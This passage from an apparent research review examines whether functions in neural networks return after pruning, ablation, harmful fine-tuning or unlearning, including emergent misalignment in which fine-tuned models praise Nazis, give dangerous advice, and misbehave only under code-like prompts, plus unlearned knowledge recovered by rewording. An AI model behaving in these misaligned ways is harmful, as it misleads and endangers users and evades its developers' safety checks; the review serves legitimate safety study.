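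Voce and colleagues then retrained only the readout, the linear layer that turns the internal state into an answer. Accuracy on the matching task partly recovered at longer delays but stayed well below its original level. Accuracy on the odd-or-even task hardly recovered.

A linear readout can only reweight what the internal state already contains. With the module silenced, a linear classifier trained on that state barely distinguished the two answers to the matching task, with an AUC of 0.58 at the difficulty level Voce and colleagues examined, so a new readout had little information it could use. Retraining the recurrent core might have worked better, since recurrent networks without the extra module learned both tasks from scratch, although they had larger cores.

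### Place names in other neurons

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, were probably the first to ask where a pruned concept returns when a language model is retrained. They used GPT-2 and two compact models, DistilBERT (66 million parameters) and DistilGPT-2 (82 million). They fine-tuned each model for three epochs (passes through the training data) to label names of people, places and organisations in news text, then removed concepts, mainly place names.

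To find the neurons for this concept, they compared each neuron's average activation on place names with its average on other words. (By "neurons" they appear to mean the individual numbers in each layer's output vectors, rather than only the MLP units.) In its simplest form, the score for neuron $i$ is

$$r_i = \left|\,\bar a_i(\text{place names}) - \bar a_i(\text{other words})\,\right|.$$

They ranked all the neurons in a model by this score, divided the ranking into groups of 100, and gave each group a saliency between 0 and 1, with 1 for the top group. They then zeroed the weights of the more salient half and retrained the model on the same task.

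The table shows the models' F1 scores, averaged over three runs. An F1 score combines how many names a model finds with how many of its labels are right.

| Model and neurons pruned | Original | Pruned | 2 epochs of retraining | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, most salient half | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT-2, most salient half | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT-2, random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

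DistilBERT regained 98% of its lost performance in two epochs. The original fine-tuning took only three, so the recovery is less impressive compared with ordinary learning than the score suggests. The scores cover every kind of name, and DistilBERT had lost nearly all of its ability to label any of them, so the damage from pruning was not limited to place names.

In DistilGPT-2, pruning random neurons did much more harm than pruning the salient ones. This raises a doubt about the saliency measure, because pruning the neurons most important for the task should do more harm than pruning random ones. A neuron may respond strongly to place names without the model using it to label them.

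Lo and colleagues report that the concept moved to earlier layers. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons with saliency above 0.5 fell from 22% to 9%, while the share in layer 4, two layers earlier, rose from 14% to 20%. In DistilGPT-2, the last layer's share fell from 26% to 8%. But in GPT-2, the salient neurons ended up spread fairly evenly over the layers, and the last layer's share rose from 0.8% to 11%.

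The retrained DistilBERT's highest average saliency was still in its last two layers, so "spread" may be a better description than "moved". Saliency is a ranking, so some surviving neurons will rank high whatever retraining does. Pruning had also removed especially many late neurons, which would shift the count towards earlier layers even without relearning. Lo and colleagues write that they corrected for the number of survivors, but that correction does not account for the late survivors being the ones that had responded least to place names. Their figures for the unpruned DistilGPT-2 also conflict, with 26% of its salient neurons in the last layer in one table and 7% in the table for the random-pruning comparison.

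Their other main claim is that the concept returned in neurons that had already responded to related words. For each neuron, they took the five words that activated it most before pruning and the five that activated it most after retraining. They converted each word into a vector that represents its meaning, averaged the vectors in each set, and calculated the cosine between the two averages. They counted a value above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship.

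One DistilBERT neuron became polysemantic during retraining, responding to a mixture of old and new concepts. It originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight they included "Maltese" and "Malaysian" alongside "Bronze" and "Egyptian".

But other examples do not fit. One of the neurons that became most salient had top words that changed from "106", "Homer", "39", "Says" and "57" to "Aires", "Civic", "Lumpur", "Clara" and "Hampshire". In DistilGPT-2, most neurons scored above 0.5 whether or not they had taken up the pruned concept, so a high score does not identify the ones that had. When Lo and colleagues repeated the experiment on DistilBERT with people's names, average similarity was 0.93 in the earliest layer but only 0.11 and 0.04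 in the last two, where saliency was highest. They warn against drawing a definite link between similarity and relearning, and the evidence that related neurons are more likely to take over a lost concept is at most suggestive.

The recovery may not have been compensation, because Lo and colleagues do not state whether they held the zeroed weights at zero during retraining. One of their captions describes the pruned neurons as inactive, which suggests that they stayed off. If so, other neurons came to respond to place names, but this could be either relocation or substitution. Lo and colleagues did not ablate the newly salient neurons to test whether the model now used them.

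### Repairing a single weight

Deleting one particular weight ruins the output of some language models. In an informal experiment, an independent researcher zeroed such a weight in an early MLP of OLMo-1B. Perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text rose from 17.4 to 2,884. Given "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in", the damaged model continued with "the ocean" and began repeating itself.

To repair the model, the researcher froze all its weights and added one trainable row of numbers to the row that had contained the deleted weight. After 400 training steps on a laptop to match the original model's outputs, perplexity was 25.2 and the model again correctly placed Tokyo in Japan. The recovery fraction is 92.7% when measured by loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. It would be 99.7% if calculated from perplexity itself, even though the repaired model's perplexity is still 45% higher than the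 original's.

The repair used many positions, even though the patch could change the position of the missing weight and so could have put it back. The patch vector was nearly three times as long as the original row, and the cosine between the two was about 0.13. Keeping only the patch's 16 largest entries made the model considerably worse. The researcher concluded that the patch was a new, distributed circuit.

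The low cosine is weak evidence for that. Each row of this weight matrix determines one number in the MLP's output. If $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $r_j$ is its weight in the original row, that number is $\sum_j r_j h_j$. Deleting weight $k$ removes $r_k h_k$, and a patch $\Delta$ does the old job whenever

$$\sum_j \Delta_j h_j \approx r_k h_k$$

on ordinary text. Many different patches can satisfy this, because neurons often activate together. Even a perfect repair that restored only the missing weight would have a cosine of $|r_k|/\lVert r\rVert$ with the original row, which could be well below 1. The patch should be compared with what the damage removed, not with the whole row.

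Since the rest of the model was frozen, later layers still read the same number in the same place. The patch could help only by changing that number, and it probably did so by recreating much of the missing signal from other neurons, which would be relocation. Comparing the number in the original and repaired models on the same text would test this directly. The experiment covered only one weight in one small model, so it shows that different weights can repair the damage but provides little evidence about what repairs usually look like.

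### Temporary and permanent lesions

Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, provide the clearest comparison between damage that can heal and damage that cannot. They studied an image network that recognises 1,714 people's faces and 423 categories of object. For each task, they identified the 20% of filters (units that detect a visual pattern anywhere in the image) in the last convolutional layer whose removal impaired performance most. Removing the face filters lowered face accuracy from 92.5% to 30.5%, and removing the object filters lowered object accuracy from 52.3% to 21.2%.

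Miao and Dobs ablated the filters only at the start of retraining in some runs, so that the filters could recover, and throughout retraining in others. Face recognition returned to its original level or above in both cases, as long as the retraining included faces. The network also recovered both abilities when both sets of filters stayed off. From accuracy alone, the temporary and permanent lesions would seem to have the same outcome.

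After temporary damage, a second ablation of the original object filters did about as much harm as ablating them had in the original network. The network had gone back to relying on them, which is consistent with restoration, though other filters' contributions could also have changed. The face filters regained more of their importance when the network retrained on both tasks than when it retrained on faces alone. Miao and Dobs suggest that competition between tasks pushes a network to reuse specialised units.

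When the face filters stayed off, other units must have taken over their function. Miao and Dobs argue that these were not the object filters, because ablating the object filters after retraining still impaired object recognition by about the usual amount. But a filter could serve both tasks without becoming less important for objects. A better test would be to ablate the object filters after retraining and check whether face recognition is impaired. Miao and Dobs did not identify the new face units, so they could not say whether another specialised group had formed or the function had become more widely distributed.

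Recovery can also begin before any retraining. Bredenberg, Savin and Kiani (2024), in *Recurrent neural circuits overcome partial inactivation by compensation and re-learning*, switched off parts of recurrent networks trained to make a perceptual decision. The networks recovered through compensation, which required no new learning, and through re-learning. An earlier version of the study reports that the size of the impairment could be predicted from changes in the network's phase plane, a map of how its internal activity moves from one state to the next. Inactivation had weaker effects in networks that distributed the computation more widely. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales* reports that animals also compensate, both within single sessions and over days.

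### Healing after pruning

Research on pruning language models for practical use rarely addresses where a function returns, but its results bear on the question. If a function could return only in particular layers, the choice of which layers to keep should affect how well the model recovers. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) removed either the layers whose removal lowered accuracy least, the layers that changed their input least, or layers chosen at random. They then fine-tuned the pruned models. In the table, 100 is a perfect score and 0 is what a model would get by guessing.

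| Layers removed | Least effect on accuracy | Least change to input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60.5 | 59.6 | Competitive |
| 50% | 42.2 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| 75% | 12.2 | 9.3 | 9.4 |

When 25% of the layers were removed, the choice of which ones to remove hardly mattered after healing, so several different sets of surviving layers could support about the same performance. At 50%, the choice mattered a great deal. Fine-tuning evidently depends on what the remaining layers can already do and cannot rebuild every ability from whatever is left. At 75%, too little was left for any method to work well.

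Hinostroza and colleagues used test scores to choose the best epoch, which probably inflates all of these numbers but is unlikely to explain the large gaps at 50%. The near-tie at 25% may mean only that the fine-tuning taught all the models the tasks.

Pruning a model can change which of its remaining parts matter most, even before retraining starts. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) pruned attention heads and MLP neurons from Llama models and ranked the remaining parts by estimated importance before and after pruning. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.95 to 0.98 when they removed 10% of the parts and 0.69 to 0.77 when they removed half. The most and least important parts tended to keep their places, while those in the middle moved most. So if a head becomes important after pruning and retraining, the retraining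 may not be the cause.

Some abilities also return more easily than others. In Jha's coding experiment, retraining restored the model's ability to predict code more fully than its ability to write correct programs. Perplexity on held-out code fell from 5.45 to 4.85, below the original model's 5.38. Jha expected this because the retraining examples resembled the held-out code and came from the original model's answers. But the model regained only about half of the performance it had lost on one coding benchmark and a quarter on the other.

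Fluency is often easier to recover than knowledge. Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, modelled the performance left after pruning a fraction $r$ of a model as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 P_0 (1-r)^{\alpha},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the original performance and $P_0$ is a correction for the task and method. A larger exponent $\alpha$ means a steeper decline. Without retraining, it was 0.22 for reasoning tasks, 0.73 for language modelling and 2.42 for question answering. Fine-tuning reduced the language-modelling exponent to 0.47. Ignoring $P_0$, this would raise the performance a half-pruned model keeps from 60% to 72%. Sengupta and colleagues used a question-answering test that supplies a passage to read, however, so the steep decline there is not a pure measure of lost facts.

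Salim and colleagues found that much of what looks like lost knowledge may be a failure to answer properly. When they removed 30% of the prunable parts of one Llama model, its instruction-following score fell from 0.74 to 0.41, and it could hardly produce correctly structured output. Its knowledge and reasoning scores declined more slowly. When they retrained pruned models, most of the gain was in instruction-following, and training on examples of instructions raised the overall average more than training on examples from the test subject alone. All of the average gains were small, around 0.01 or less.

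Knowledge scores probably recover less than fluency because almost any retraining text contains examples of grammar and coherent answers, while a particular fact may not appear in it at all. If the fact depended on deleted weights, retraining on other text cannot supply it. But if the model had only stopped giving usable answers, restoring that ability would make the fact appear to return. The smaller recovery is therefore consistent with some facts being gone, but it does not show which ones.

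### Scores above the original

A recovery fraction well above 1 is evidence of new learning, because restoring the old mechanism would only return the model to its old level of performance.

In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) damaged a mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE, to imitate two forms of aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury. Patients with Broca's aphasia have trouble producing grammatical speech, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. The researchers replaced the weights of selected experts with random numbers. One version of the model lost the experts that had mattered most on a grammar test, and the other lost those that had mattered most on a test of sentence meaning.

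These experts were not necessarily specialists. The team damaged each of the model's 1,024 experts in turn, and the grammar score fell at least slightly for 1,020 of them. Damaging the top 10% of experts produced speech such as "classic classic classic classic classic peanut butter and jelly sandwich".

The team then froze the damaged experts and trained the rest of the model, first on everyday dialogue and, in a separate experiment, on 70% of the test examples, keeping the other 30% for testing. The meaning score is the correlation between the model's and people's ratings of how similar two sentences are.

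| | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.4% | 0.569 |
| Damaged | 57.4% | 0.089 |
| Trained on dialogue | 65.4% | 0.210 |
| Trained on test examples | 98.9% | 0.619 |

Dialogue training gave recovery fractions of 0.44 for grammar and 0.25 for meaning, while training on test examples gave 2.31 and 1.10. The intact model got a quarter of the grammar questions wrong, so regaining its old mechanism could not explain the retrained model's grammar score of 98.9%. The surviving experts must have learned something extra, perhaps patterns specific to this test. The old mechanism may also have returned.

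An undamaged copy trained on the same examples would have been a useful control. If it also reached about 99%, the result would mainly show that the test is easy to learn. The dialogue result has a similar weakness, since the same training might have raised the intact model's score. But the dialogue recovery is at least partial and comes from text that wasn't designed around the tests, so it is better evidence about rehabilitation than the higher scores. In every case the damaged experts stayed frozen, and Wang, Sun and colleagues compare the process to healthy brain regions compensating for damaged ones.

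DistilGPT-2 also exceeded its original score in the place-name experiment, rising from 0.434 to 0.507. Lo and colleagues probably pruned it before it had finished learning the task, and the retraining continued that learning.

### Repeated ablation

If a function returns after one ablation, repeating the process might eventually use up the places where it can return. Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tried this on DistilGPT-2, using "deception" to mean only making false statements on request. Kapelko used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. In each of ten cycles, Kapelko removed up to 50 features that were more active on false statements than on true ones, then fine-tuned the model on false statements alone for several epochs.

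In each of ten cycles, the deception score dropped after ablation and came back during fine-tuning. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from about 41.5 to 56.5 over the ten cycles. Kapelko concludes that deception is distributed through the model and that recovering it damages other language abilities.

The experiment does not establish either point. Training a model directly on false statements should teach it to produce them again, whether or not any of the old mechanism survives. Perplexity rose mainly during the fine-tuning, and such narrow training could by itself make a small model worse at ordinary text. Kapelko acknowledges that ablating random features would have been a useful control. Running the same fine-tuning without any ablation would have been another. Also, the deception score measures how strongly features respond to false statements, not how often the model makes them.

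In Kapelko's experiment, the model could shift the function back onto features that earlier cycles had supposedly removed, and the score did not reflect this until Kapelko changed how it was calculated. Fine-tuning also altered the model's internal representations so much that the old list of features became invalid. Blocking the same numbered features throughout the experiment raised perplexity to 120 after the first round. Because the labels change, a feature that appears new after retraining may be an old one under a different number.

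## Does reversing harmful training bring back the original mechanism?

Harmful training changes what some parts of a network do but doesn't remove any of them, so retraining on good data could in principle return each part to its old job. The best evidence that this happens comes from Chhabra and colleagues, who corrupted GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) and then retrained the model on correct sentences. Models made broadly malicious by bad training also regain good behaviour quickly. But nobody has mapped the mechanism behind good behaviour in nearly as much detail as the IOI circuit, so it is much harder to tell what came back.

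### Two ways to corrupt a circuit

Chhabra and colleagues damaged the model by training it on two sets of 6,360 IOI sentences with wrong endings. In the name-moving set, a random name replaced the right one, as in "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to Stephanie". This penalised the model for copying any name from the sentence. In the subject-duplication set, the sentence ended with the repeated name, "Mark" in this example, which rewarded the model for copying the wrong name.

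After three epochs of training on random names, the model still ranked the right name first, so checking only the top-ranked name would not have revealed the damage. But the margin was small. For "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave milk to", the model assigned a logit of 21.70 to "Mary" and 21.40 to "Elizabeth", which makes Mary only about 1.35 times as probable as someone who isn't in the sentence. The name movers had stopped copying. Chhabra and colleagues traced the fault to the S-inhibition heads, which now turned the name movers away from both names instead of only the repeated one.

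Subject duplication did more visible damage and drove the logit difference down to −11.06. The name movers now copied the subject and lowered the indirect object's logit. The negative name movers also reversed and began to lower the subject's logit. The S-inhibition heads still influenced the name movers slightly, but ablating them no longer made a significant difference.

In both cases, cross-model patching showed that most of the change was in the heads of the original circuit, though a few other heads also acquired the corrupted behaviour. Training on a third dataset, which replaced the second mention of the subject with a new name ("Tim gave flowers to Rebecca"), left the circuit almost unchanged. Its sentences still ended with a name from earlier in the text, which may be why the name movers remained.

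### The evidence for restoration

Retraining on correct sentences restored performance after both kinds of damage. Head 9 in layer 9, one of the main name movers, again attended to the indirect object and copied it. Chhabra and colleagues repeated the circuit search and found a circuit much like the original, with a few additional heads. On its own, this circuit reproduced 95% of the recovered model's performance after the name-moving damage and 96% after subject duplication.

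The same pattern appeared on another task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1717 to the year 17" with a later year. The score is the probability the model gives to later years minus the probability it gives to earlier ones. Three epochs of training on examples in which the war ended before it began lowered the score to −97%. Most of the attention heads dropped out of the circuit, and the MLP in layer 9 switched from favouring later years to favouring earlier ones. After three epochs of clean retraining, the score was 94%, the lost heads had returned to the circuit, and the MLP favoured later years again.

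The form of the damage makes restoration plausible. After subject duplication, the name movers still copied a name from the sentence, but it was the wrong one. Reversing a few late steps is probably a smaller change than building a new mechanism elsewhere, and training tends to make small changes first.

### Comparing with a fine-tuned model

The recovered name movers were stronger than the originals, which suggests that retraining did more than undo the damage. The extra strength probably came from the clean sentences used for retraining, which Chhabra and colleagues had also used in a separate experiment on undamaged GPT-2 small. In that experiment, training on the sentences raised the logit difference from 3.55 to 6.32 after one epoch, 11.56 after three and 26.83 after a hundred. They call this effect circuit amplification.

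Most of the amplification comes from the old heads. After three epochs, the original circuit produces a logit difference of about 9.3 by itself, compared with 3.1 before fine-tuning, and newly recruited heads add 2.2. Some old heads also change roles. Head 10 in layer 10 was a backup name mover, but after three epochs it behaves like an ordinary name mover, and its direct contribution grows from 0.4 to 1.8. Even the negative name movers get stronger, although they lower the right answer's score.

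After clean training, head 10 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, a backup head, moves names even in a model that was never damaged. So finding that it moves names in a repaired model but not in the original doesn't establish that it took over from a damaged name mover. Only a comparison with an undamaged model given the same clean training can show whether the damage contributed to the change.

The year task allows a rough version of this comparison. The original model scored about 84%, the recovered model 94% and a clean fine-tuned model 95%, so the recovered model did about as well as clean training would have made it. For IOI, Chhabra and colleagues compare the recovered circuits mainly with the original one.

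The model may also have learned the task afresh from the clean sentences, since separately trained models tend to learn similar IOI algorithms. The return of the same individual heads is better evidence of restoration than the return of the algorithm, because a model trained from scratch would not be especially likely to use head 9 in layer 9. But the damaged heads may have kept enough of their old weights to be the easiest to retrain.

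Restoration is still the best description of what happened, because the original heads do their original job again, although more strongly than before and with some help from new heads. The evidence comes from one small model on two narrow tasks. The damage was concentrated in a few known heads, and the retraining targeted exactly the behaviour that had been lost. Few real cases of harmful training are likely to meet these conditions.

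### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a much less tidy case. Training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user had not asked for. The model began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. When the same code came with an explanation that it was for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

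Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment by asking a model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment but above 50 for coherence. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. Models also differ in susceptibility. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only two of twelve open-source models, though other teams have produced it in several smaller ones.

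Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They applied a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to the model's middle layer and ranked the features by how much more active they became after bad training. They then tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means changing the model's activations by adding or subtracting a multiple of a feature's direction.

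Ten features stood out. The most important, which Wang and colleagues named the toxic persona, responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the badly trained models suppressed such answers. It was also more active in every misaligned model they examined than in any aligned one. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm.

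Their explanation is that the model learns many characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. Making a malicious character more active is an easy way for the model to fit the bad examples, but that character also behaves badly in other situations. The toxic persona is unlikely to be the full explanation, because steering with it made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) also found that misalignment returned under longer training even when a chosen set of such features was blocked.

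Bad training also weakens features that support good behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation became more active after bad training, while those for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant became less active. Subtracting a single harmful feature reduced one misaligned model's share of misaligned answers to close to 1%. In some cases, adding back weakened features worked about as well.

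These steered models are clear cases of compensation. Their weights are still as the bad training left them, and constant steering keeps their behaviour aligned. A model can therefore have a misalignment rate near zero, even one that is stable across many questions, without any of the original mechanism being restored.

### How quickly good behaviour returns

Retraining works quickly. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on the same amount of correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

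Fast recovery alone is weak evidence that the original mechanism stayed intact during the harmful training, because a small change can suppress a harmful mechanism as quickly as it can remove one.

Some of the apparent speed may also come from the datasets. In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The model seemed to realign within 40 examples and stay aligned through the second round of risky advice. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

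They conclude that rapid realignment largely disappears when answer length is controlled. Their results support a narrower claim, because they still describe realignment soon after the lengths were matched. Only the resistance to further bad training clearly disappeared. If the model had partly learned to give long answers, and long answers happened to be safe, its good behaviour came from a new habit, which would be closer to substitution than to restoration.

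The original model was easy to misalign, so the fact that the repaired model is also easy to misalign does not show that the repair was superficial. A better test would be whether the second round of harmful training works faster than the first. If it does, something from the first round probably survived the repair.

Rao and colleagues also tracked the direction in which the trained weights moved. An earlier study had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden change of direction. Rao and colleagues saw such a change around step 200 of the first bad phase, but the model's behaviour did not change at the same time. In later phases the direction oscillated whether the model was getting better or worse. This signal therefore cannot show whether an old mechanism has returned, at least in the one model they studied.

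### Repair in the same domain and in others

If retraining reverses the specific thing the model learned from the harmful examples, correct examples of the same kind should repair it best. If retraining acts on something more general, such as a persona, almost any good examples should work.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic comparison in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They made twelve bad datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and paired each with a good version. They trained a model on each bad dataset, then tried to repair it with each good one. Most repairs brought misalignment close to zero, whether or not the good dataset matched the bad one in subject and task.

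Misalignment spread less evenly than repair did. For example, a model trained on bad tutoring misbehaved most on tutoring questions. This contrast suggests that repair does not work by reversing the bad training one example at a time. But differences between the repairs are hard to see when most scores are close to zero.

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, tried to reverse misalignment with even less related data. They trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular aesthetic preferences, which raised its average score on four measures of misalignment from 0.03 to 0.49. Further training on any one of correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general-knowledge questions or recognising its own writing lowered the average to between 0.05 and 0.08. On two open models, correct advice worked best, and on one of them self-recognition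 was the least effective of the four.

Tagade and colleagues think harmful training disrupts the model's normal character rather than installing a coherent evil one. When they asked most of the misaligned models "Who are you?" a hundred times, they got widely varying answers, many of which did not name the model or its developer. This could be the same change that Vetter and colleagues saw when assistant-identity features weakened. If so, training on any ordinary task might help the model return to its usual character, which would count as restoration. But the repair experiments measured only behaviour, so they don't establish that the old character returned.

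One of their results is hard to reconcile with the idea that correct advice just strengthens the original mechanism. A Qwen model given correct financial or medical advice before the bad financial training ended up more misaligned than one given no preparation, even though the same data repaired the damage best when used afterward.

Other kinds of repair data are much less effective. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on an equal mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, then trained it further on 1,712 examples of one of three kinds. Quality is a grade out of 100 for the model's answers to medical questions it had not seen in training.

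| Further training | Misaligned answers | Quality of medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | about 22 |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% | about 60 |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | about 73 |
| Corrected answers to the original questions | 2.4% | 75 |
| *Undamaged model* | *about 0.5%* | *85.5* |

Training on corrected versions of the harmful answers reduced misalignment no more than training on correct answers to other medical questions, so the repair again did not need to revisit the original questions. Training on ordinary chat was much less effective, perhaps because the harmful training had already included it. The model had learned to chat normally while giving bad medical advice, so training on more chat would change little.

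Epifano also had the corrected answers written to roughly the same length as the bad ones and chose chat answers of similar length, so length can't explain why the corrections worked so much better than chat. This is somewhat reassuring after Rao and colleagues' result, although a repair with 1,712 examples is far longer than one with 40.

The last column of the table shows that the repair did not return the model to its original state. Misalignment had almost vanished, but the quality of the medical answers was still more than ten points below the undamaged model's. Epifano leaves open whether the repair removed the harmful tendency or only suppressed it.

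Wang and colleagues tentatively suggest that, in their models, repair in the same domain reverses the bad training more effectively, while repair in another domain mainly suppresses its wider effects. The model they repaired with secure code wrote less insecure code afterwards than the one they repaired with health advice. But training on secure code teaches a model to write secure code whether or not it removes the persona. The result shows that health advice left the narrow habit in place, but it is weak evidence about what either repair did to the cause of the broad misalignment. Measuring the toxic-persona feature in both repaired models would be more informative.

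### Removed or suppressed?

Testing a model on ordinary questions can't establish whether retraining has restored its original mechanism. Suppose, as an invented example, that a harmful persona pushes the original model towards bad answers with a strength of 1, and bad training raises this to 6. Retraining could lower the strength to 1, restoring the original mechanism, or leave it at 6 and add an opposing push of 5 from another part of the model. The net push is 1 in both cases, so the two models behave alike on ordinary questions. But if an unusual prompt weakens the opposing push from 5 to 2, the second model's net push rises to 4 and the misbehaviour returns.

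The obvious prompts to test are those that resemble the harmful training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. On the standard questions, the rate of misaligned answers was close to zero. When they added an instruction to write the answer inside a Python template, much like the format of the insecure code, the rate rose about tenfold, to 0.41%, whereas GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers.

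So the repair left a small remainder. With eight questions, a hundred answers to each and three training runs, 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400, and they were concentrated on two of the questions. Dubiński and colleagues found similar results with another set of benign data and with a different model, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Mixing the good and bad examples in a single round of training produced much clearer suppression. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% benign chat gave less than 0.4% misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 25% when the template was present. The model had apparently learned to misbehave only in settings that looked like coding. By contrast, training on benign chat afterwards seems to have removed most of the misalignment, even in the setting where it was strongest.

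The small amount of misalignment that remains under the code template has two possible explanations. The repair may have trained the model to suppress the persona in ordinary conversation, with less effect inside the template. Or it may have weakened the persona itself, but less thoroughly in code, which the chat examples never covered. Repeating the test on a model repaired with secure code would help distinguish these explanations. If that model shows no misalignment under the template while the chat-repaired model still shows some, the coverage of the repair data matters, and a developer who knows what the bad data looked like could choose repair data from the same domain.

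### A persona that was already there

What counts as restoring the original mechanism depends on whether the bad training created the harmful mechanism or only made more use of one the model already had. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026) presents evidence favouring the second possibility. Nadaf started with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had received no bad training and gave it the same response twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, any difference in the model's activations reflected the description of the speaker.

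For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four directions in the 5,120-dimensional residual stream that best captured this difference. The average overlap between the resulting subspaces was 0.513, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. The model therefore already represented recklessness in much the same way whether the subject was medicine or code.

Nadaf then tested whether bad training uses this subspace. Removing it from the activations throughout the bad fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the reckless direction to the untouched model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is good evidence that the subspace is involved, but the model trained without it also failed to learn the narrow bad advice in its training data. Nadaf may therefore have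 removed the model's ability to represent any reckless character, along with the specific route to broad misalignment.

Removing the same subspace after the bad training was much less effective, eliminating only 36% of the misalignment (error range 17% to 52%). Either the bad training had created other routes to the same behaviour, or removal at this stage is a weaker intervention. In both cases, a repair that targeted only this subspace would probably leave much of the misalignment in place.

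Editing the weights after training did not work either. Nadaf edited them to clear the subspace, then injected the reckless direction at increasing strengths to see when misalignment returned. It returned at the same strength as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the direction had re-formed inside the space the edit was meant to clear. The edits may have targeted the wrong weights, since the directions they were meant to remove overlapped with the one that carried the misalignment only about as much as random directions would. Editing weights is also very different from retraining on good examples, so its failure here does not mean that retraining fails too.

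If Nadaf is right, finding the harmful persona in a repaired model would not show that the repair had failed, because the original model also contained it. Restoration would mean that the persona is no more active or easier to trigger than in the original. The injection test could check how easily it is triggered, since a restored model should need about as strong an injection as the original before it misbehaves. If a much weaker injection is enough, some effect of the bad training has survived. If the model needs a much stronger one, the retraining has probably added a safeguard the original lacked.

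## When unlearned knowledge returns, had it been lost?

Unlearning is damage that developers do to a model deliberately and want to be permanent. They may need to remove private data or copyrighted books, or may want to remove information about a dangerous subject. The surest method is to train a new model without the material, but this is usually too expensive for a large language model. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing model to try to make it behave as if it had never been trained on the material.

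Researchers have repeatedly found that a little more training brings unlearned knowledge back, sometimes even when the training text doesn't contain it. The training might teach the model the knowledge again, create a new route to information the model still stores, or remove whatever was suppressing an intact mechanism.

Unlearned knowledge sometimes returns without any further change to the weights, so it cannot have been rebuilt. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, changed only the wording of their prompts and recovered an average of 51% of the forgotten answers about news stories and 31% of those about the Harry Potter books. They tried several wordings per question, so lucky guesses may account for some of this recovery, but probably not most of it.

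### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify forgetting by how accurate the model is after a short round of relearning. They fine-tune the unlearned model on no more text than is in the forget set, the material it was meant to forget. Forgetting is reversible if accuracy on the forget set returns almost to its original level, and irreversible if a large drop remains. It is catastrophic if the model also loses accuracy on material it was supposed to keep.

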